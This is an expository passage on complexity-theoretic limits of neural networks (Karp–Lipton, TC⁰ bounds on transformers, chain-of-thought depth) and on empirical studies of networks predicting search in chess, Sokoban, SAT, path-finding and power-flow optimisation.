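The hierarchy sorts questions by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate. SAT is on the first level, because the question is only whether there is a solution. The second level includes questions about games in which the spoiler sets some variables and the other player then sets the rest. The question is whether there is a winning reply for every choice by the spoiler. Each further turn adds a level. Most theorists believe that every level contains harder questions than the one below. A collapse to the second level would mean that games with ten turns were no harder than games with two.

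The proof swaps the order of the two turns:

1. Suppose small circuits solve SAT. By asking them about altered formulas, as in the earlier search-to-decision reduction, we can build a somewhat larger circuit that outputs a solution whenever one exists.
2. Take a game in which the spoiler moves first. If the other player always has a winning reply, this circuit finds it.
3. So we can ask instead whether there is a small circuit whose reply wins for every choice by the spoiler. Any circuit that passes proves that winning replies exist, even if it fails on other formulas.
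4. The new question starts with "there is" instead of "for every". In a longer game, the swap puts two turns of the same kind next to each other, and they merge into one. Repeating this leaves two turns.

For example, in the earlier game where the spoiler controls x, a circuit that outputs y=1, z=1 for every x passes the test in step 3.

If the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, no family of networks whose size grows polynomially with the formula is exact on all formulas. This includes networks that write out their reasoning for a polynomial number of steps, since we can chain the repeated passes into one larger circuit. But the theorem is about how network size grows with formula size, so it doesn't rule out a practical network that solves every formula with 200 variables.

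The theorem also does not rule out networks that do less. A network can store the answers to recurring instances, aim for an approximate score such as 87.8% of the best cut, or succeed on most instances from one particular source.

Training can't do the search in advance for every source of formulas, though. Suppose that for every distribution over N-bit formulas, some modest network solved at least half of the solvable ones. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that some random mixture of modest networks would solve each solvable formula with probability at least 1/2. If we draw N + 1 networks independently from the mixture, the probability that they all fail on a given solvable formula is at most $1/2^{N+1}$. There are at most $2^N$ formulas, so some set of N + 1 networks solves every solvable formula between them. Running all the networks in this set and checking their answers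 would give a modest exact solver, which the Karp–Lipton theorem makes implausible.

So unless the hierarchy collapses, there are distributions on which every network of modest size fails more than half the time. Lipton and Neal Young published this kind of argument in 1994. It doesn't establish whether such a distribution resembles any problems people need to solve, or whether anyone could sample from it in a reasonable time.

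### Preparing for one map or one rulebook

Often a large part of a problem stays the same from one instance to the next. A route planner, for example, uses the same road map all year, and only the start and destination change. Marco Cadoli, Francesco Donini, Paolo Liberatore and Marco Schaerf developed a theory of such cases around 2000. In their theory, preprocessing can take unlimited time, but it must turn the fixed part into a data structure of polynomial size, and answering each query must then take polynomial time.

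Preparation greatly speeds up finding the quickest route between two places, a problem that was already in P. Hannah Bast and colleagues reported in a 2015 survey that a standard search on a map of western Europe took about two seconds. After roughly five minutes of preparation, a method called contraction hierarchies needed about a tenth of a millisecond, so fewer than 150 routes were enough to make up the preparation time.

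Some hard problems also become easy when the search is done in advance. Suppose a car maker has a fixed formula describing which options fit together. Finding the formula's backbone, the set of options that have the same value in every valid car, may take a very long search. But each option has only two possible values, so the company can store whether each value is compatible with the rules and then immediately answer any question about a single option.

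If customers may ask about any combination of options, there are too many questions to store. Henry Kautz and Bart Selman showed in 1992 that no preparation of this kind works for every formula unless the hierarchy collapses. Their argument uses one big formula that contains every possible three-variable clause, each with its own switch:

(not s or x or y or z)

The clause is already true when s is 0, so it has an effect only when s is 1. Any 3-SAT formula with 100 variables can then be specified by choosing which of 1,293,600 switches to set to 1. The big formula depends only on the number of variables, so its prepared form would be advice for all 3-SAT formulas with that many variables, and the Karp–Lipton theorem applies.

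Jehoshua Bruck and Moni Naor proved a similar result in 1990 for error-correcting codes, where the code stays fixed and only the garbled message changes. Training a model to predict an agent is therefore easier when the agent always works in the same environment than when it can face any environment, but it still isn't always easy.

### Too few steps in sequence

A network can be large enough for a problem and still perform too few steps in sequence to solve it. Each layer of a transformer reads only the results of the layer below, so in one pass information goes through at most as many steps as there are layers. A longer input adds computation within each layer but doesn't increase the number of sequential steps.

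William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that circuits in the class TC⁰ can compute anything a single pass can, if the number of layers is fixed and the model stores each number with about log n bits. TC⁰ circuits have polynomial size and fixed depth, and they use majority gates as well as AND, OR and NOT gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1, which lets the circuits count in a few layers.

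Theorists believe that TC⁰ is much smaller than P. If so, some of the easy problems from earlier sections need too many sequential steps for a transformer to solve in one pass. Nim isn't one of them, because counting gates can compute all the columns of an exclusive-or at once. But deciding whether a Horn formula has a solution can take thousands of steps that each depend on the one before. In the software example, the editor required the fonts, and the two together required the graphics library. Horn satisfiability is also P-complete, meaning that a simple translation turns every problem in P into it. So if TC⁰ ≠ P, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve all Horn formulas in one pass, although an ordinary program can solve them in linear time. Linear programming is P-complete too, so the same limit on transformers applies.

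This limit applies to the worst case, so a network might still get nearly all instances right. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, therefore look for tasks on which shallow circuits also fail on average. Their main example is like tracking five cups through a list of n rearrangements, each drawn at random from a set of 60 called A₅. This takes n easy steps. But if constant depth is weaker than logarithmic depth, as theorists believe, no TC⁰ circuit does noticeably better on long lists than guessing, which is right one time in 60.

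Random lists are hard because any list can be turned into a random one that leaves the cups in the same final position. The conversion inserts a random rearrangement followed by its reverse between each pair of neighbouring rearrangements, then merges each inserted rearrangement with the original one next to it. A shallow method that was reliable on random lists would therefore work on every list.

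He and colleagues trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote down the running result after every step answered correctly at all lengths. When the researchers erased these notes before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained without notes solved short lists but failed on longer ones, and adding layers only changed the length at which they failed. Models that wrote some notes, but fewer than one per rearrangement, didn't solve the task either.

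The team also erased the written reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of math problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on these problems, so the drop is evidence that these models rely on their written steps, but not that every model must.

Proving limits on narrower networks doesn't require the assumption about TC⁰. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) credits Chen, Peng and Wu with the first unconditional limits on multi-layer transformers of the kind used for language models. They showed that when the input specifies L functions, a transformer with L layers can apply them one after another only if its width grows as a power of the input length.

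### Naming in one pass what an agent found in many

Suppose an agent searched for 10,000 steps and a predictor has one pass to name the result. A wide enough network can test 10,000 independent candidates side by side, but if each step depended on the last, it needs a shortcut that skips most of the sequence. Sometimes a shortcut exists. For example, an agent that moves a depot along a road in small steps ends up at the average position of the shops, which a shallow circuit can compute. For the cups there is probably no shortcut, and training can't create one, because the limit holds for any weights.

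Written reasoning removes the depth limit. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so writing 10,000 words gives it 10,000 passes in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that transformers with a polynomial number of written steps can solve exactly the problems in P. The model's size is still limited, so Karp–Lipton still applies to SAT.

The written steps also raise c. In the delivery example, a network that takes 0.1 seconds per pass and writes 500 words takes 50 seconds, against 60 for the planner. Training then saves time overall only after 8 million maps instead of 1.34 million. With 600 words it never does. A predictor that writes out the agent's own steps is back to replaying the agent, and its only gain from training is that it no longer needs the agent's program.

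The predictor can't avoid this by producing the notes all at once. He and colleagues prove that if a model's reasoning raises its accuracy above what shallow circuits can reach, no shallow computation can closely imitate that reasoning. Replacing the notes with filler words doesn't raise accuracy above that level. But once the notes are finished, a single pass is enough to read the answer from them. An observer who receives the agent's log may therefore need little computation to identify its conclusion, even when predicting it from the problem alone would take thousands of steps.

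### Circuit bounds found by AI since August 2026

AI systems have found several new circuit lower bounds since August 2026. None of them proves that SAT needs large circuits or that TC⁰ is smaller than P, so the limits on exact networks and on single passes still depend on unproven assumptions.

Some of the results concern algebraic circuits, which only add and multiply. In August an OpenAI model proved that computing the permanent of an n-by-n table takes at least about $n^2 \log\log n$ of these operations. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, called it the result that excited him most, while commenters replied that it applied a known method and was weaker than existing bounds for other polynomials. The November proofs of VP ≠ VNP went much further, but they too leave open the limits of circuits that operate on individual bits, such as a trained network running on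 a computer.

The proved lower bounds for general Boolean circuits are tiny. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the record for a function in P as about 3.5 gates per input bit. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis led to the first bound above linear, though only about $n\sqrt{\log n}$, for E^NP, a much larger class that allows exponential time and answers to NP questions. Nobody has proved even this much for a problem in NP, and the limit on exact networks would need a bound above every polynomial.

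The main theorem of Chukhin and colleagues, which Claude Opus 5.5 found, does not help here. The theorem is that either an exponential-time version of NP needs circuits of nearly the largest possible size, or a variant of VP ≠ VNP is true. Chukhin and colleagues note that the variant follows from VP ≠ VNP over any one field (a number system with the usual arithmetic). According to Aaronson, the November proofs cover every field except those in which 1 + 1 = 0. The second alternative is therefore true, so we can't infer from the theorem whether the first is.

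Several results concern circuits of fixed depth that have AND, OR and NOT gates but can't count:

- OpenAI found a function that needs more than $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$ gates in three layers, a barrier that had stood for four decades according to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026).
- Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, reports an extension of that bound to every fixed depth.
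- *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) gives bounds for two search problems, one of which is finding vectors in a list that have no 1 in a position they all share.

These circuits model transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits, however long the input is. Theorists proved in the 1980s that these circuits can't compute parity, so the new results strengthen limits that already held without any unproven assumption. The new results don't cover circuits with majority gates.

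Progress is much slower for circuits with majority gates or the similar threshold gates. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds* (Nag, 2026) proves that some problem in E^NP needs nearly $n^3$ wires in circuits with two layers of threshold gates. Showing that one pass can't solve Horn formulas would require a bound above every polynomial, for every fixed number of layers and for a problem in P.

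*Every Layer Counts* (2026) describes why such bounds are difficult to prove. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in the 1990s that most known methods for proving them would also provide a test that distinguishes pseudorandom functions from truly random ones. Threshold circuits with four layers can probably compute pseudorandom functions. If those functions are secure, those methods must fail for circuits with four or more layers.

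## What trained networks achieve when they predict search results

The proved limits on trained networks are too weak to show how well a network can predict a real chess engine or planner, so researchers have to measure it. Chess suits this well because an engine can label as many positions as computing resources allow.

### A network in place of Stockfish

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of that search a transformer can replace. They took the positions from 10 million online games and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds per legal move to estimate the chance of winning after that move. The 15.3 billion estimates took about 8,864 days (24 years) of processor time.

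The transformer learned to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To play, a program runs it once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and chooses the move with the highest prediction. The program itself does not search the opponent's replies.

The comparison included Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero. Leela's policy network suggests moves, its value network estimates who is winning, and its search uses both.

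| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela, policy network alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network alone | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 search simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |

Differences in Elo rating predict how players will score against each other. The large transformer, rated 412 points below Stockfish, would score about 9% against it. Leela gained 566 points from searching, so its policy network alone would score about 4% against the full system.

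The transformer can't have memorised many of the puzzles, since only 1.33% of their starting positions appeared in its training data. In a smaller experiment, a 9-million-parameter model predicted Stockfish's top move in 63% of test positions, where a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. The 63% figure slightly understates the model's accuracy, because Stockfish sometimes rated several moves equally and the test accepted only one. If the model's errors were independent, it would correctly predict 40 moves in a row about once in 100 million attempts.

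The network trained on about 530 million positions. By the earlier break-even rule, it would save computation only after choosing more than 530 million moves, or playing about 13 million games of 40 moves each.

#### More layers, and games it could not finish

If the network searches internally, extra layers should help, because each one adds a step in sequence. Ruoss and colleagues compared small models with the same number of parameters and different numbers of layers:

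| Layers | Puzzles solved | Top move named |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

Going from 4 layers to 8 helped a great deal, but going from 16 to 32 didn't. This is only weak evidence that extra steps stop being useful, because the deeper models had narrower layers to keep the parameter count equal. The dip at 4 layers also suggests that something other than depth affected the results.

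The transformer sometimes failed to finish games that it was winning. The researchers had recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took, so mate in three counted the same as mate in five. The transformer also has no record of its earlier moves, so it could keep switching between winning plans without completing any of them, and then draw or make a mistake. When it played people and bots, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the transformer's top five moves if all five had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, so those games still used a little search.

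### Chess networks since 2024

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that represents each square separately and adjusts how the squares influence one another based on the position. It learned from games in which Leela searched 600 positions per move. With one pass per move, it reached 2374 on the same rating scale as the 2024 transformer, using about 1/56 of the computation. When it evaluated the position after every legal move, it reached 2466 and solved 97.2% of the puzzles.

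The new network also made the full Leela engine more than 100 points stronger, so better predictions didn't make search redundant. Two other recent projects measured how much search improves a single network, using their own rating scales. According to *CHSM8* (2026), search raises the rating of the program ChessLFM from 1687 to 2001, but each move takes about 30 times as long. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a rise from 1658 with no search to 3251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search still added 137 points.

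Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tried to improve the Chessformer network by having it play against itself without search. The best version gained about 17 rating points, and accuracy on tactical puzzles rose from 93.9% to at most 94.9%. Training on puzzles alone raised that accuracy to 96.8% but made the network 258 rating points weaker in full games, so predicting puzzle solutions is a poor substitute for predicting good moves in general.

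They also measured how often the original network found every move of a forced checkmate:

| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

The decline occurs partly because a longer mate gives the network more chances to go wrong, but the first move itself also seems harder to predict when the mate is further away. After the right first move of a mate in five, a mate in four remains. If the network solves these as often as other mates in four, it must find the first move in about 58.0/77.2, or 75%, of the mates in five. The same calculation gives 94% for mates in three. One would expect this drop if the network could look only a limited distance ahead.

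### Looking ahead within a single pass

Leela's policy network learns to predict which moves a search will favour. It could do this by recognising patterns or by working through future moves itself. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs of the latter in about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024).

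In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its internal values for h4 should affect its immediate choice, even though the first move is to g6. The researchers tested this by activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the network on the real position and on a slightly altered one, chosen so that the alteration greatly changes the network's preferred move but hardly affects the weaker network.
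2. In one layer, replace the real run's values for a single square with those from the altered run.
3. Let the real run continue, and measure how much less likely the right move has become.

Doing this to the square of the player's next move, such as h4, had an average effect equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, the most sensitive one in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

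Jenner and colleagues also interfered with the flow of information between squares, which about 1.5 million numbers called attention entries control. In over a tenth of the puzzles, zeroing the single entry that links the square of the next move back to the square of the first was enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. They also trained a simple classifier to read the player's next move from the network's internal values. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same method on an untrained copy of the network.

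These interventions are strong evidence that future moves influence the network's choice, at least in difficult tactical positions, but they don't show that the network compares several lines and picks the best. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides some evidence that it does. In puzzles with alternative lines, disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the classifier was less accurate for moves further ahead.

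In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a newer Leela network evaluates candidate moves at the same time, along largely separate paths. This is compatible with a search, but also with the network applying many learned rules side by side.

#### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

A network's look-ahead doesn't always determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found which move Leela's policy network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the right move but the final output did not. On these puzzles, the network still showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found.

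Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, but the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers shifted its internal values away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The network therefore seems to combine look-ahead with a learned preference for safety. This preference is often useful but can override a correct calculation.

Leela's value network rated the position after the right move as better than the position after the chosen move in 97.0% of these cases. A program that evaluated each legal move separately would thus have avoided most of these errors. This may partly explain why Leela's value network plays better than its policy network.

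### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Deciding whether a level has a solution is PSPACE-complete. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays Sokoban well. It repeats the same few layers several times before each move. It learns from rewards, whereas Leela's policy network learns to predict another program's choices. The Sokoban network shows that training can produce planning without a built-in search.

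Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers to read from the network's internal values where the player would walk and which way each box would go. They then used the classifiers to change the network's plan. In 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, they altered the values so that the plan avoided the short route. The network took the long route and still solved the level in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer they altered. With random changes of similar size, it did so in 28% to 34% of trials. Making the network push a box along the longer route succeeded less often, in 56% to 81% of trials.

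In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) read box movements from a similar network 50 steps in advance with over 90% accuracy. The plan improved when the network had more time. Six extra rounds of computation before the first move raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. The network had also learned to walk in circles, which gave it more time to compute, although each step reduced its reward.

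The two teams disagree about whether this is a search. Bush and colleagues saw the network extend plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and abandon routes that didn't work. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as producing several plans, scoring them and choosing the highest-scoring one. They found no internal scores for competing plans and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense.

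Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later worked out part of the method:

- Certain internal values record the direction in which the player or a box will leave each square.
- The network extends these paths one square at a time, from both ends.
- When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, so that another route can replace it.
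- Where paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Erasing the stored path values reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other stored values reduced it by 10.5%. Strengthening the extension step by a factor of 1.4 enabled the network to solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels. In these respects the network runs a search-like procedure, in which suppressing weaker paths partly serves the function of comparing scores.

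The procedure worked less well on larger levels without this adjustment. After the 2024 team replaced the network's output stage so that it could accept any grid, the network solved 221 of 486 levels (45%) that fitted within its training size and 64 of 484 (13%) that were larger in both directions.

#### Predicting a planner from its plan

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Chung, Niekum and Krueger trained networks to predict an agent's next five moves in Sokoban. They counted a prediction as correct only if all five moves were right. One of the agents was MuZero, a DeepMind system that searches through a learned model of the game. Given the position and MuZero's current action, the predictor was right 40% of the time, and 87% of the time when it also received the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most.

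In the second case, MuZero had already done most of the computation, and the predictor only had to predict whether MuZero would follow its plan. The 40% isn't an upper limit for prediction without the plan, since the predictor had only 50,000 training examples. The network of Guez and colleagues has no separate search, and access to its internal values improved predictions of its moves only moderately.

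### Formulas, graphs and block puzzles

In 2018 Daniel Selsam and colleagues introduced NeuroSAT, a network that learned to predict whether a formula has a solution. It keeps a list of numbers for each clause, variable and negated variable, and updates these lists from one another over many rounds. The researchers generated the formulas in pairs that differed in one entry of one clause, so that one formula had a solution and the other did not. The network therefore couldn't do well just by counting clauses or variables.

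NeuroSAT correctly predicted whether formulas with 40 variables had a solution 85% of the time. For 70% of the formulas that had one, the researchers could read a solution from the network's activations, although no training example had included a solution. Training on yes-or-no answers therefore produced a solver, which isn't surprising given the search-to-decision reduction.

NeuroSAT seemed to answer "no" when it hadn't found a solution, without having ruled one out. Its success rate fell on formulas with up to 200 variables, but partly recovered when it ran for more rounds than in training. Ordinary solvers are far more reliable on formulas of this size.

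Researchers have since tested language models on similar problems. Rishi Hazra and colleagues reported in 2025 that the models' accuracy fell sharply on random 3-SAT formulas in the hard region near the threshold of 4.27 clauses per variable. The fall was smaller for DeepSeek's R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning. Also in 2025, Anjiang Wei and colleagues turned formulas into word puzzles. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right on 65% of the hard puzzles that had no solution, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Current models are much stronger, so these figures are mainly useful for showing which instances were harder.

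Leyan Pan and colleagues trained transformers on the written steps of a SAT algorithm. The transformers did well on new kinds of formulas of the sizes they had trained on, but much less well on longer ones. So even a network that has learned to reproduce an algorithm's steps may fail on inputs longer than those it trained on.

#### Finding a path

Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan showed in 2024 that ordinary training can fail on a very simple search. Their graphs have several arms of equal length that meet at a hub. The network receives the links in random order and has to write the path from the hub to a goal at the end of one arm. After the first step, it can find each next point by looking up a single link, but to choose the first step it has to trace the whole arm back from the goal.

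The networks learned the easy steps but guessed the first one, so with five arms they got it right 20% of the time. The same networks could learn the task if they wrote the path backwards from the goal, so they were capable of the necessary steps. Tracing only half of the arm doesn't improve the first guess, so training didn't reward learning part of the method. This result supports Christiano and Kulveit's side of the dispute over language models.

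In work presented in 2025, Abulhair Saparov and colleagues mixed goals at many distances in the training examples, so networks could improve by learning to search a little further. Small transformers trained this way learned to search. In each layer, the network combined each point's list of reachable points with the lists for the points already on it, so the distance covered could grow exponentially with the number of layers. But the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and neither larger networks nor written intermediate steps fixed this.

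Puzzle size also mattered in planning tests with written reasoning. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues found in 2024 that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of standard puzzles about stacking up to five blocks, but only 23.6% of those with 6 to 20 blocks. Models soon improved, and in late 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp reported that GPT-5 solved about as many planning-competition tasks as LAMA, a well-known search program. GPT-5 did worse when they replaced meaningful names in the tasks with arbitrary ones, which suggests that it relied partly on familiar descriptions. These models can write many steps before answering, so their results show how well they can search in writing rather than how well they can predict in one pass.

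### When the same problem keeps returning

Grid operators regularly decide how much each power station should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading any line. This problem is called optimal power flow. The full problem is NP-hard, but a common simplified version is a linear program. The grid stays almost the same from one day to the next, while demand changes.

The dairy from the earlier linear program shows why this helps. Suppose cheese always earns more per tonne than butter, both are profitable, and the dairy can never sell enough cheese to use all its capacity. The best plan is then to make as much cheese as it can sell and use the remaining capacity for butter. If capacity is K and the sales limit is D, the plan meets two limits exactly:

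$x = D, \qquad x + y = K$

The amounts change with K and D, but the same two limits always apply. A predictor only has to identify these active constraints, and solving two equations then gives the exact plan. If butter sometimes becomes more profitable, there is a second pattern, in which the dairy makes no cheese.

Sidhant Misra, Line Roald and Yeesian Ng studied such patterns in power grids in 2018. A grid can have a huge number of possible patterns, but in many of their test systems a small number covered nearly all the demand variations they sampled. Dimitris Bertsimas and Bartolomeo Stellato extended the approach to problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their network picks one of the recorded patterns, which includes the values of those variables, and a quick calculation finds the values of the others. In tests on energy management, investment and robot motion, it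 was up to 100 to 1,000 times faster than Gurobi, a leading commercial solver.

Other networks predict the power levels directly. Xiang Pan, Tianyu Zhao and Minghua Chen reported in 2019 that theirs was about 100 times faster than a standard solver on the simplified problem, with almost no increase in cost. They added a correction step to keep each plan within the grid's limits.

An operator can also estimate how often a new pattern will appear. The Good–Turing estimate, which Bertsimas and Stellato use, is the share of recorded instances whose pattern has occurred only once. If 20 patterns have occurred once in 10,000 instances, the chance that the next instance has a new pattern is about 0.2%. The estimate is reliable only if new instances come from the same distribution as the old ones. If a power line breaks, for example, the recorded patterns may no longer apply. For linear programs,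 the operator can check a predicted pattern with the dual multipliers and run the full solver if the check fails.

### What the successful cases have in common

The experiments differ in what the network had to predict and where the instances came from, so their accuracy figures aren't directly comparable.

| Task | What the network predicts | Source of instances | Effect of larger or longer instances |
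|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Values of moves, or the move itself | Human games and self-play | Accuracy falls from 99.9% for mate in one to 58.0% for mate in five |
| Sokoban | The agent's own next move | Generated levels, then human-made ones | 45% solved within the trained size, 13% on larger grids |
| SAT | Whether a solution exists | Random pairs that differ in one entry | Success falls, but extra rounds recover part of it |
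| Finding a path | The next point | Random graphs | Learning becomes harder, even for larger networks |
| Power flow | Power levels or active constraints | One grid with changing demand | Depends largely on how many patterns recur |

The power-flow networks have the easiest conditions because most of the problem stays fixed, small errors do little harm, and for linear programs a quick check can catch a wrong answer. Chess positions rarely repeat after the opening, but a chess network can also tolerate small errors. The 9-million-parameter model chose a different move from Stockfish in more than a third of positions and still played well, because the second-best move is often nearly as good. In SAT, a single wrong value can invalidate a solution, and random formulas have few patterns that a network can reuse.

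Networks usually did better when they could use more computation on each instance. Leela gained from search, the Sokoban network from waiting before it moved, and NeuroSAT from extra rounds. Training had made their first guesses much better than chance, but it hadn't removed the need for further search on each instance.
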